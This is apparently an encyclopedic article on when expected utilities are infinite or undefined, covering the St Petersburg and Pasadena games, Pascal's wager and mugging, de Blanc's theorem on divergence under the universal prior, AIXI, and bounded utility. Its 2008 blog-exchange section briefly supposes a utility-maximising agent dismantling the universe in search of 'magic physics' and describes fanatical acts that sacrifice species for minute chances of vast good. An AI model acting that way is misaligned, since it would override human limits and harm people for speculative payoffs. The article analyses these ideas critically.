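# Infinite expected utilities, and whether an expected utility can be bounded or estimated with error bounds

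## How an expected utility can be infinite or undefined

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It grew out of Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for wagering on God and an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin game, and people now apply it to ordinary decisions such as buying car insurance. The theory ranks actions by their expected utility, which is the average of how good their possible results are, weighted by how probable each result is. For some actions this average is infinite or undefined, because it grows without limit or never settles on a value as more of the possible results are counted. The theory then cannot rank the action against its alternatives in the usual way.

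### The calculation

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. A gamble (also called a "lottery" or "prospect") is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so any action with uncertain results is a gamble. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

The philosophers Hájek and Jackson give a small example in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. A fair coin pays you $10 on heads and costs you $1 on tails, and you value every dollar equally. Taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and refusing it has an expected utility of 0, so you should take it.

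Changing the scale on which utility is measured doesn't change how the options rank. If every utility in the example is doubled and then increased by 3, the bet has an expected utility of 12 and refusing has 3. The ranking stays the same because only ratios of differences between utilities are meaningful, and on both scales the step from refusing to winning is ten times the step from losing to refusing. Rescaling also can't make an infinite expected utility finite, because a sum that grows without limit still does so after every term is shrunk by the same factor.

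A gamble with finitely many outcomes, each of finite utility, has a finite expected utility. An expected utility can be infinite or undefined only if some outcome is itself infinitely good or bad, or if the gamble has infinitely many outcomes whose utilities are unbounded above or below.

### The St Petersburg gamble

Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the puzzle in a letter of September 1713, using a die. Gabriel Cramér simplified it to a coin in 1728, and Daniel Bernoulli's treatment of 1738, in the journal of the Imperial Academy in St Petersburg, gave it its name. The modern version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* sets it out, runs as follows. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first toss, the player wins 2 units of utility; on the second toss, 4; on the third, 8; and so on, doubling each time. The expected utility is

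(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Every prize is finite. Half of all plays pay 2 units, three quarters pay no more than 4, and only one in 512 pays more than 1,000. The expected utility is infinite because each further toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, and so adds one unit to the sum. Alan Hájek and Harris Nover defend this infinite valuation by comparing the game with shortened versions of it. If the bank ends the game and pays nothing when heads has not come up by the tenth toss, the expected utility is 10. With a limit of a thousand tosses, it is 1,000. The full game is at least as good as any shortened version, so it must be worth more than any finite amount. Each step of the argument is hard to fault, but it has the odd consequence that a player who accepts it should prefer a fresh play to the prize from the last one, however large, because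 that prize is finite and the game's expected utility is infinite.

The early answer was that money loses value as one gets richer. Cramér suggested taking the square root of the number of coins as their utility. In his version of the game, which pays 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, the expected utility is then about 1.71, the utility of roughly 2.9 coins. But Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that if the prizes grow fast enough to make up for the declining value of money, the expected utility is infinite again. Modern statements of the game therefore specify the prizes in utility rather than money.

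The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey objected on more practical grounds that anyone offering the game is a liar, because no bank is large enough to honour it. He may well be right about every actual bank, but Hájek and Michael Smithson observed that if you give the offer even one chance in a trillion of being honest, your expected utility for accepting is a trillionth of infinity, which is infinity. The same is true of any action that might, however improbably, lead to your playing the game.

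When two gambles both have infinite expected utility, comparing their expected utilities can't show which is better, even when one clearly is. Ord (2025) gives two examples in *Evaluating the Infinite*. Playing the St Petersburg gamble for certain is clearly better than a half chance of playing it, and doubling every prize clearly improves the gamble, but all three options have the same infinite expected utility.

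### Sums that have no value

Now let the payoffs alternate in sign. Heads on the first toss wins 2 units, heads on the second toss loses 4, heads on the third wins 8, and heads on the fourth loses 16. The expected utility of this gamble is

1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

and the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 for ever. Group the terms in pairs from the start and the answer looks like 0. Set the first term aside and pair the rest, and it looks like 1. If you add up all the gains separately from all the losses, you get infinity minus infinity, which is not a number of any kind. The swings can also widen. Ord uses the series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, so that someone who stops counting after an odd number of terms finds the gamble attractive and someone who stops one term later finds it repellent.

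A gamble with an infinite expected utility still ranks above every gamble with a finite one, and expected utility theory fails only when comparing it with other gambles whose expected utility is infinite. If a gamble's expected utility is undefined, the gamble is neither better than doing nothing, nor worse, nor equally good. Hájek and Jackson point out that an inequality fails to hold when one side of it is undefined.

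A gamble can also have no defined expected utility even though the sum converges when its terms are added in one particular order. In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, a coin is tossed until it first lands heads, on toss n. The player receives 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n if n is even. In the order of the tosses, the terms of the expected utility are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which sum to about 0.69. But if each positive term is followed by two negative ones, the same terms sum to half that figure. By a theorem of Bernhard Riemann's, other orders can produce any finite total, or plus or minus infinity. Nover and Hájek imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards that someone drops and picks up in a different order. This does not seem to change the game, so its value should not depend on the order of the tosses.

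A computed sum with a correct error bound may still not give an expected utility, as the Pasadena game shows. A program that adds the game's terms in toss order can compute 0.69314… to any number of digits. There is also an error bound, a maximum distance between an estimate and the true value: after n terms, the total is within 1/(n + 1) of the series' limit. This bound is correct for the sum in toss order, but it applies to the game's expected utility only if some further argument justifies using that order.

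### Infinite goods, and finite goods without limit

In Pascal's wager, a single outcome has infinite utility. If God exists, wagering for God brings salvation, whose utility Pascal took to be infinite. Every other combination of choice and outcome has finite utility. Let p be your probability that God exists and f the finite utility of wagering for God if God does not exist. The expected utility of wagering for God is (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f), which is infinite for any p above zero, while the expected utility of not wagering is finite. The argument was meant to persuade anyone who assigns a probability above zero to God's existence.

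As Hájek noticed, Pascal's argument supports other actions as strongly as it supports wagering for God. If you toss a coin to decide whether to wager, your expected utility is half of infinity plus something finite, which is still infinite. The same is true if you wager only when ticket number 1 wins a million-ticket lottery. Perhaps every action leaves some chance that you will end up wagering for God, and if so, every action has the same infinite expected utility.

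Once an infinite evil is possible as well as the infinite good, the options no longer even tie. Suppose you give some small probability q to a rival deity who punishes, without limit, people who take Pascal's advice. The expected utility of wagering then contains both p × ∞ and q × −∞, and their sum is undefined. It stays undefined even if p is a million times q, because multiplying an infinity by a positive number doesn't change it. (Pascal may not have believed in an infinitely bad outcome; Hájek and Jackson read him as holding that damnation is less vast than mercy.) The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* discusses this old difficulty of rival gods as the many-gods objection.

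An agent that gives every infinite possibility a probability of exactly zero can never learn that it was wrong, because under the usual rule for revising probabilities, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. Joe Carlsmith makes this argument in *On infinite ethics*, using examples that don't depend on religion. Some respectable cosmologies imply a universe with infinitely many people very much like you, facing choices very much like yours. Evidential decision theory rates an act partly by what it is evidence for, and if you give money to charity instead of taking a family holiday, that is evidence that they all do the same. Your act then counts as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many holidays, so even this ordinary choice leads to infinity minus infinity again.

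Pascal's mugging leads to a similar result without any infinite outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky devised it in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep this promise is one in 10 quadrillion. Handing over the wallet therefore has an expected utility of about 100 happy days, while its contents are worth only one happy day to him, so he hands it over.

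The difference from the wager matters because the classical axioms of expected utility theory exclude infinite goods. One of them, continuity, requires that if you prefer salvation to $1 and $1 to nothing, then some chance of salvation, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good to you as the dollar. No such chance exists if salvation is infinitely good, because any positive probability of it is better than the dollar and a zero probability is worse. The mugger's offer satisfies continuity, since some small chance of a quadrillion days is worth exactly a dollar.

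The expected utilities are also well defined when the agent considers only one mugging. A hundred is more than one, so the ranking is definite, though hard to believe. The expected utilities can become infinite or undefined when the agent considers other possibilities of the same kind. Someone who gives a little credence to 10¹⁸ days of happiness presumably gives a little to 10³⁰ and to still larger numbers. If the promised days grow at least as fast as the credences shrink, the terms do not shrink toward zero, and the sum behaves like the St Petersburg gamble. Some people might also respond to being given a wallet by causing an immense stretch of misery, a possibility that Hájek and Jackson raise too, and with enough of those the sum can behave like the alternating gamble. Whether real agents' credences shrink fast enough to prevent this is a substantive question, but it has been proved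 that they do not for an agent who has unbounded utilities and is open to every computable hypothesis.

### A blog exchange in 2008

Several of these ideas came up together in the August 2008 comments on *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a blog post about biologists who had expected evolution to arrive at solutions that humans would find decent. One commenter, Carl Shulman, saw the same wishful thinking in people who assume that an agent maximising good consequences would behave sensibly. He suggested that it might instead dismantle the universe in search of "magic physics" that generates enormous utility.

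A commenter who wrote as Unknown then quoted what Bostrom calls the fanaticism problem, which arises under a rule that puts the chance of infinite good ahead of everything finite. Suppose an act raises the probability that the world contains infinite good by 0.00000000000001%, and has no offsetting effect on the probability of an infinite bad. The rule requires the act even if it is certain to destroy a million human species and practically certain to achieve nothing. Bostrom adds that finite stakes raise much the same problem, because a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe will outweigh whatever else is at stake if the catastrophe involves enough people. Unknown concluded that maximising an unbounded utility function necessarily leads to fanaticism, in that the agent will give up any sure finite good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough good.

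Another commenter, J_Thomas2, objected to the proviso about offsetting effects, writing that the problem becomes much more complicated if there is the slightest chance that the slaughter does infinite harm. Nick Tarleton replied that any action always has a nonzero chance of causing an infinite bad, and also an infinite good, and that the same divergence occurs with utilities that are finite but unbounded. This reply undermines Unknown's argument, because if the sum includes both infinities, expected utility maximisation neither requires nor forbids the slaughter.

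J_Thomas2 then asked how, in that case, anyone could put error bounds on the estimate. He imagined a person who has killed 500 million people because the calculations favoured it, and who adds, "I have absolutely no way to tell how correct my calculations are". He suggested that something might be wrong there.

### What the error bounds would be bounds on

J_Thomas2 asked for error bounds on "your estimate of your utility function", but his example is about expected utility, and the errors in the two can differ. An agent may be unsure how good an outcome is, how probable it is, or what the sum over all outcomes comes to.

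People are often unsure how good or how probable an outcome is, and this is often harmless. Hájek and Jackson ask how probable it is that your neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry, and how much you value your neighbour having one. Few people could answer either question with a precise number, but a range is often enough. In the earlier coin bet, suppose that winning is worth between 9 and 11 units and that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. The bet's expected utility then lies between 3.0 and 6.2. These error bounds are far apart, but both are above zero, so the bet is still worth taking.

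This method fails when the stakes are infinite. If the probability of an infinite good is between 0 and 0.1, the good contributes nothing to the expected utility if the probability is 0 and an infinite amount otherwise. Narrowing the range helps only if the new range excludes zero or contains only zero.

An expected utility can be infinite or undefined even when the agent knows every utility and probability exactly. In the St Petersburg gamble the sum is infinite, so any finite estimate of it is infinitely far off. The alternating gamble has no expected utility to estimate, because its sum has no defined value.

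A finite expected utility may also exist without the agent being able to tell how far off an estimate of it is. This case is probably the closest to that of the man with the 500 million deaths. Any real calculation leaves out possibilities nobody thought of. Suppose these have a combined probability of one in a million. If all utilities lie between −1,000 and 1,000, the omission shifts the total by at most 0.001, as Unknown calculated in the same thread. Without such limits on utility, the agent cannot use that probability to bound the error, which could be large enough to reverse the sign of the total.

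That last calculation is one reason to bound the utility function, which is the most direct of the main responses. A second response is to keep utility unbounded but restrict the probabilities so that the sums converge. A third is to accept infinite expectations and compare them by finer rules than a single value of infinity allows. A fourth is to ignore sufficiently tiny probabilities, though some philosophers argue that this is worse than fanaticism, strange as fanaticism is.

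## Why an agent that takes every computable hypothesis seriously gets no finite answer

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with its data. He proved that if the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, no action it hasn't yet tried has a finite expected utility. Roughly, this is because a short program can describe an enormous utility, and a short program can't be very improbable. For such an agent, the bigger promises of Pascal's mugger therefore don't become less believable fast enough to keep the expected utility finite.

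### Computable hypotheses and the universal prior

A function is computable if some program returns its value for every input after a finite number of steps. Many programs run forever on some inputs, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones do. A computable hypothesis about the world is a program that takes what the agent does and returns what the agent then observes. Any theory precise enough to simulate counts, and so do many theories nobody would propose, such as the theory that the laws of physics hold on every day except one.

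To calculate an expected utility, an agent needs a probability for each of these hypotheses. The usual proposal is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It gives every program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates this with binary strings. A two-line program can print zeros forever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones needs a counter and several more lines. The probability of a string is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it, which is also the chance that a computer will print the string if coin tosses determine each bit of its program.

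The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Neth points out that in a sufficiently odd language, a sequence that switches from zeros to ones is simpler than one that stays at zero forever. Priors based on different languages converge as data come in, but they can disagree badly before then.

Two other features of the universal prior will matter for error bounds. No program can compute it exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print a given string. Its probabilities can also add up to less than 1. Some programs print 0000 and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more, so the weight of 0000 can be greater than the combined weight of 00000 and 00001.

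AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter devised, uses a prior of this kind. It weights all computable environments by their simplicity and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that no computer could run it exactly. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) assume that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the weights on future rewards have a finite sum. AIXI's total utility is then bounded, so it falls outside de Blanc's theorem, which applies to an agent with the same prior and an unbounded utility function.

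### The short argument

Suppose that utility is computable and has no upper limit. Now take a program that goes through possible worlds in a fixed order, computes the utility of each, and produces the first one whose utility is above n². Its instructions are the same for every n. Only n itself changes, and writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, which is 20 bits when n is a million. If the fixed instructions take C bits, the prior gives this hypothesis a probability of about 2⁻ᶜ/n. Its contribution to the expected utility is then at least

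n² × 2⁻ᶜ/n = 2⁻ᶜ × n,

which grows without limit as n increases. The constant C may be huge, but that only delays the point at which the terms pass 1. (The program also has to mark where n ends. This costs a few more bits and makes the probability slightly smaller than 1/n, but it doesn't change the result.)

The agent's experience can't rule out such worlds if the program that simulates them also reproduces everything the agent has observed. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished note posted online, describes a program that first reproduces those observations and then simulates one long, happy human life m↑↑↑m times, where the arrows denote repeated towers of powers. For m = 2 this number is only 4, but for m = 3 it is a tower of threes more than seven trillion levels high. Changing m from 2 to 3 adds at most a bit or two to the program. If each further happy life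 adds the same amount of value, the expected utility diverges.

The note assumes that the universe runs on a machine with a scratch area whose contents aren't real, so that only the lives simulated at the end count. Its author admits this is strange. Both arguments also assume a particular rate at which probability falls as programs get longer. An agent could penalise length much more severely, and then n² would no longer grow fast enough. A faster-growing function could replace n², but the agent could then adopt a harsher penalty. De Blanc's proof covers every computable penalty at once.

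### De Blanc's proof

De Blanc numbers the agent's possible actions, the possible observations and all possible programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. The environment is an unknown function from actions to observations. The agent has tried finitely many actions and remembers the results.

The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that agrees with the results so far. There must also be a computable rule that takes a program's number and returns a positive lower bound on the probability of that program's hypothesis, though the probabilities themselves needn't be computable. The universal prior satisfies this condition because a program's length determines its weight, and we can measure the length without running the program.

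Utility depends on the observation and is unbounded in at least one direction. De Blanc allows the utility function to be uncomputable, as long as its absolute value is never less than that of some unbounded computable function. Given any number, a program can then search for an outcome whose utility is at least that large in absolute value.

For any action k that the agent hasn't tried, let B(x) be the largest number that any of programs 0 to x returns on input k, ignoring programs that never finish. If program 0 returns 3, program 1 runs forever, program 2 returns 50 and program 3 returns 7, then B(0) and B(1) are 3, and B(2) and B(3) are 50. De Blanc compares B to the Busy Beaver numbers, introduced by Tibor Radó in 1962, which measure the most that a program of a given size can do before it stops.

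B is greater than any given computable function infinitely often. Suppose instead that B exceeded some computable function f only finitely many times. Adding a large enough constant to f would then give a computable function F that was greater than B everywhere. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, there is a program that can use its own number, p, to return F(p) whatever its input. Program p is one of the programs that B(p) takes into account, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

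De Blanc then turns each program n into a hypothesis about the environment. For an action the agent has already tried, the hypothesis gives the result the agent saw. For any other action, it runs program n on k and returns an outcome whose utility has an absolute value at least as large as the program's output. If program n finishes on k, this hypothesis is computable and fits all the data, so the agent must give it a positive probability. Because the translation from n to the new program's number is mechanical, there is a computable, nondecreasing function q such that the hypothesis made from program n has a probability of at least 1/q(n).

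For each x, take the program that produced B(x). The hypothesis made from it has a utility of size at least B(x) and a probability of at least 1/q(x). Since q is computable, B(x) is at least q(x) for infinitely many values of x, and for each of them

probability × size of utility ≥ (1/q(x)) × q(x) = 1.

B grows without limit, so these values of x yield infinitely many different hypotheses. The sum for the expected utility of k therefore has infinitely many terms of size at least 1. A sum can converge to a finite number only if its terms shrink towards zero, so this one doesn't. Replacing q with a thousand times q gives infinitely many terms of size at least 1,000, and the same works for any other multiplier.

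If no utility is negative, the expected utility is infinite. With large utilities of both signs, it can be undefined. More data won't help, because the constructed hypotheses are built to match whatever the agent has seen. A bounded utility function always gives a finite expected utility. Combined with de Blanc's result, this means that for computable utility functions, expected utilities converge exactly when the function is bounded.

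Comparing two untried actions by subtracting one's terms from the other's, hypothesis by hypothesis, doesn't produce a finite answer either. The hypotheses in the proof could cancel in this subtraction, because they return the same outcome for every untried action, but a small change to the construction prevents this. In the changed version, each hypothesis returns its enormous outcome only after action k, and some fixed, ordinary outcome after every other untried action. These hypotheses also fit the data, and by the same reasoning they contribute infinitely many large terms to the difference between k and any other untried action.

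### Policies and perceptions

In the 2007 setting, an agent takes one action and sees one result. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the theorem to an agent that alternates between acting and observing forever. The agent chooses a policy, a rule that gives its next action for every possible history, and utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions. If programs can find perceptions that guarantee arbitrarily high utility, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If they can also find perceptions that guarantee arbitrarily low utility, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

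The construction is much the same as before. A program searches for an initial sequence of perceptions that guarantees a high enough utility, and the environment then gives the agent those perceptions no matter what the agent does.

This argument requires utility to depend only on perceptions, an assumption de Blanc calls perhaps the most philosophically questionable in the paper. He compares it to assuming that a person cares about their perception of their family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves. Most people's values aren't like that, and de Blanc accepts that his theorem doesn't cover them. If utility depends on more than perceptions, expected utility may or may not be finite, depending on the utility function. But in the example of the simulated lives, the sum still diverges for a person who cares about the lives themselves, which suggests that dropping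 the assumption won't make expected utility finite for every plausible utility function.

De Blanc also describes an unbounded utility function that gives finite expectations. The utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that prints it. An environment then can't produce much utility unless its own program is long, and long programs are improbable. Under the example prior in de Blanc's paper, which gives program number i a weight of 2⁻ⁱ, the sum converges. The theorem doesn't apply to this function because it is uncomputable, and no program can search for sequences of high utility. It is hard to imagine anyone having this utility function, but it shows that unboundedness alone isn't enough to cause the divergence.

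### A disputed counterexample

A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, tried to refute the 2007 theorem with an explicit example. Its author numbered some possible worlds 1, 2, 3 and so on, gave world i a probability of 3/4ⁱ, and chose the worlds so that no action in world i had a utility above 2ⁱ. The probabilities add up to 1 and utility has no upper limit. Yet the expected utility of any action is at most

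3 × (2/4 + 4/16 + 8/64 + …) = 3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3.

The arithmetic is right, but as several commenters pointed out, the author had chosen which worlds to include. De Blanc's agent must give a positive probability to every computable function that fits its data, and the list omitted nearly all of them. One commenter described a function that matched world 4 on the list for every action tried so far but returned something quite different for all other actions. The agent's data could not distinguish the two functions, yet the list included only one. The author conceded the error.

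So the example's calculation is correct for an agent that takes fewer hypotheses seriously. Whether that could be reasonable is a separate question, which belongs with the case for restricting the probabilities.

Another commenter accepted the theorem but thought it easy to oversell, because the divergence comes from a requirement the commenter found peculiar. The agent must have a computable lower bound on the probability of program n even when nobody knows whether program n ever finishes, and so whether it expresses a hypothesis at all. The divergence does depend on this requirement. If the agent could first find out what utility a program leads to and then reduce the program's probability to match, the sum would converge. But the requirement is peculiar only if probabilities are supposed to depend on what programs do when they run. The universal prior bases them on simplicity, so the agent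 can get a lower bound just by reading the program.

A third objection in the thread was that nothing matters much after the heat death of the universe, so there's no need to worry about infinite sums. This doesn't apply to the 2007 theorem, which sums over infinitely many rival hypotheses about the result of a single action, not over time.

### How the running total behaves

Suppose you are deciding whether to pay for a village well. You calculate the expected utility by adding possible results one at a time, starting with the most likely. The numbers in this table are made up.

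| Possible result | Probability | Utility | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The well works as planned | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| The water makes people ill | 0.05 | −20 | −1 | 8 |
| A child saved by the well cures a disease | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁶ | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| A child saved by the well starts a war | 10⁻⁸ | −10⁷ | −0.1 | 8 |
| Beings unknown to physics reward the gift | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁴ | 10,000 | 10,008 |
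| Other such beings punish the gift | 10⁻²⁵ | −10³¹ | −1,000,000 | −989,992 |
| Still more powerful beings reward it | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁴⁸ | 100,000,000 | 99,010,008 |

After four rows the total seems to have settled at about 8, and most people would stop there. The fifth row is so large that the earlier total is negligible beside it, the sixth reverses the sign, and the seventh reverses it again. Most of the outlandish possibilities you could add next would change the total very little, because they are neither very good nor very bad. But under the assumptions of de Blanc's theorem, no matter how many rows you have added, a later row will change the total by more than a million.

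People normally treat a rough calculation as an approximation to a fuller one. They include the main effects and expect further analysis to change the answer by less and less. If the sum diverges, there is no finite expected utility for the 8 in the fourth row to approximate.

### Error bounds on one history and on the average

J_Thomas2 asked in 2008 how anyone could put error bounds on an estimate of this kind. Error bounds can be easy to find for the utility of a single history, even when they are impossible to find for the expected utility.

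De Blanc's 2009 definition of a computable utility function includes error bounds. It requires two programs that read the history so far, one returning a lower bound on the utility of the complete history and the other an upper bound. As the history gets longer, both bounds converge to the true utility.

Suppose that every perception is a whole number. Let the utility of a history be the first number, plus a bonus of 1/2ᵗ for each later step t at which the number is even. The remaining bonuses can add at most 1/2 in total after the first step, and at most 1/1,024 after ten steps, so the agent can calculate the utility of any one history as accurately as it needs to. But the first number can be arbitrarily large, so this utility function is unbounded, and by de Blanc's theorem the expected utility of every policy is infinite.

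Unknown's calculation, which used limits on utility to bound the effect of overlooked possibilities, has a general form. Suppose that every utility lies between 0 and some fixed number M. The agent has evaluated some of its hypotheses, and their probabilities add up to m. Multiplying each of these probabilities by the corresponding utility and adding up the results gives a partial sum. The hypotheses it hasn't evaluated have a combined probability of 1 − m. At worst they all have utility 0 and add nothing, and at best they all have utility M and add M(1 − m). So

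partial sum ≤ expected utility ≤ partial sum + M(1 − m).

If M = 1 and m = 0.97, the gap is 0.03, so an action with a partial sum of 0.40 has an expected utility between 0.40 and 0.43. An action with a partial sum of 0.45 on the same hypotheses is better, and the agent can ignore the remaining 3% of its probability when choosing between them.

No such bound exists without M. The remaining 3% may include a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million and a utility of a billion, which would add 1,000 to the total. Any proposed error bound fails if a remaining hypothesis has probability p and a utility larger than the bound divided by p. This holds even if m is 0.999999.

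Even with a known M, the gap M(1 − m) may never shrink to zero under the universal prior. Suppose 5% of the prior's weight belongs to programs that run forever without printing anything. The agent can't evaluate these programs, because they make no predictions, and it can't dismiss them, because at any given moment it can't distinguish a program that will never print from one that is slow. So m never exceeds 0.95, and if M is 1 the gap never falls below 0.05, however long the agent computes.

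Dropping the silent programs and scaling up the rest until their weights add up to 1 gives the same upper and lower bounds as before. The agent doesn't know how much to scale the weights by. It knows only that the total weight of the useful programs lies somewhere between m and 1, so it has to allow for every possibility in that range.

The agent can divide its partial sum by m and keep updating the result as it evaluates more hypotheses. These estimates converge to the rescaled expected utility. Leike and Hutter call such a procedure an anytime algorithm, because you can stop it at any time and read off a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the true value if the program has run for long enough, but nobody can tell whether it has, and the agent never has an error bound that shrinks to zero.

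### Approximating from below

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine how much of an expected utility a program can compute when the agent's beliefs have gaps of this kind. They generalise AIXI from rewards to utility functions over whole histories. They call a quantity lower semicomputable if a program can produce a rising series of numbers that converges on it, and upper semicomputable if a program can do the same with a falling series. A quantity that is both is estimable, because you can run the two programs side by side until their answers are as close together as you need.

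To calculate an expected utility, an agent has to decide what to do with its missing probability. One option is to treat it as the chance that the agent dies and the history ends. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance instead. The agent then considers every complete probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as its incomplete beliefs do, and takes the lowest expected utility among them. In effect, this assigns all the missing probability to the worst possible continuation of the history.

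Whether the missing probability is treated as death or as ignorance can change the agent's decision. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at every step and receives a reward of 1 or 2 respectively. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Each time the agent chooses action 2, there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the end of the interaction means death, with no further reward, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent should always choose action 1. If the missing probability is ignorance, the pessimistic rule assumes the worst continuation. That continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, because 0 isn't a possible reward in this environment, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3. The rule recommends the risky policy because it assumes that nothing worse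 than the lowest possible reward can happen.

Wyeth and Hutter proved that this worst-case expected utility is lower semicomputable if the utility function is non-negative, lower semicomputable and continuous, and the agent's beliefs are lower semicomputable, as the universal prior is. Continuity means that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. A program can therefore approximate the expected utility from below by taking the first n steps of each history, using the lowest utility that any continuation could give, and then increasing n. The value of the best policy is also lower semicomputable, since a program can work on every policy in parallel and keep track of the highest value found so far.

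This gives lower bounds that converge to the expected utility, but in general no program can compute upper bounds that do the same. Take a utility function that is 1 for histories beginning with a particular string and 0 for all others. The utility of every history is easy to compute exactly, and the expected utility is the prior probability of the string, which a program can approximate from below. If a program could also approximate that probability from above for every string, the universal prior would be computable, and it isn't. So the expected utility may not be estimable even when utility is bounded and its value for every history is estimable.

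A floor on each action's value isn't enough to rank two actions. If the floors are currently 0.6 and 0.4, the second action may still turn out to be better. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1. If the agent has accounted for 97% of its probability, the second action is worth at most 0.43, so the first is better. If it has accounted for only 70%, the second could be worth as much as 0.7. Leike and Hutter found a related difficulty with AIXI, which must choose the action of highest value. When two actions are exactly equal, either will do, but it is hard to establish that they are equal. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. A program can eventually settle on such an action, although nobody can tell when it has done so.

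The result about approximation from below can fail if the agent treats missing probability as death and some rewards are negative, because dying then spares the agent possible losses and is no longer the worst case. Learning can also cause problems, because an agent that updates on an observation divides by the observation's probability, which it can only approximate from below. As that estimate rises, the quotient can fall, so the updated probabilities are often no longer lower semicomputable. Wyeth and Hutter show that the agent can largely avoid this problem. A policy that was best at the start remains best later, except in cases of probability zero, and an agent that wants to choose again can skip the division, because it affects all the options equally.

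The theorem's most important limit here is that it doesn't cover any unbounded utility functions. Wyeth and Hutter assume that the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, which makes every continuous utility function bounded. Suppose a continuous utility function were unbounded. Then at least one of the finitely many first steps would have continuations whose utilities have no bound, and so would at least one of the second steps after it, and so on. Following those steps forever would give a single history, and the same would be true of every opening stretch of it. No opening stretch could determine the utility of that history even roughly, so the function would not be continuous. The earlier example, in which utility depended on the first whole number the agent saw, could be both continuous and unbounded only because it allowed infinitely many possible perceptions.

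## The case for a bounded utility function

If all of an agent's utilities lie between two fixed numbers, every expected utility does too, whatever probabilities the agent uses. The St Petersburg gamble then has a finite value, and de Blanc's theorem does not apply to the agent. Convenience would be a weak reason to believe that goodness has a limit, though, and people who defend a bound usually argue instead that anyone whose preferences between gambles are coherent already has a bounded utility function.

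### Why diminishing returns are not enough

Daniel Bernoulli took the utility of wealth to be its logarithm. As Peters (2010) explains in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, Bernoulli's idea was that an extra coin adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. The original coin game then has a finite expected utility. If we ignore the player's existing wealth, a game that pays 2, 4, 8 coins and so on is worth about as much as 4 coins for certain.

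Menger's objection of 1934 applies to every unbounded utility function. If utility has no upper limit, some outcome has a utility of at least 2, another of at least 4, another of at least 8, and so on. A gamble that gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has an infinite expected utility, because each term of the sum is at least 1. With Bernoulli's logarithm, the first four prizes can be about 7, 55, 2,981 and 8.9 million coins. With Cramer's square root, they can be only 4, 16, 64 and 256 coins. An unbounded function that grows more slowly than the logarithm requires larger prizes, but they always exist.

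*Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (Muller and Marwala, 2019) reports that the paradox led economists to conclude that either utility or the number of tosses must have a limit. A limit on utility makes the gamble's expected value quite modest. If no outcome is worth more than 2³⁰ units (about a billion), the first thirty tosses contribute 1 unit each and all the later ones together contribute 1 more, for a total of 31. Raising the limit a thousandfold increases the total only to about 41.

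Menger's construction shows that an unbounded utility function allows infinite expectations. It doesn't show that a reasonable person would ever assign the probabilities it uses, so someone can accept his proof and restrict the probabilities instead of bounding the utility function. The argument from Leonard Savage's axioms is harder to avoid.

### Savage's axioms

Savage, a statistician, published *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. He assumed neither probabilities nor utilities. He started with possible states of the world, acts that lead to some consequence in each state, and an agent's preferences between acts. *On rereading Savage* (2021) goes through his seven axioms, which in plain words are roughly these:

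1. The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences don't go round in circles.
2. When two acts have the same consequence in some states, those states make no difference to which act is better.
3. If one consequence is better than another, it is better whichever states turn out to be the relevant ones.
4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
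5. The agent isn't indifferent between all consequences.
6. If one act is better than another, the agent can divide the states into events so small that changing what either act does on any one of them leaves the preference as it was.
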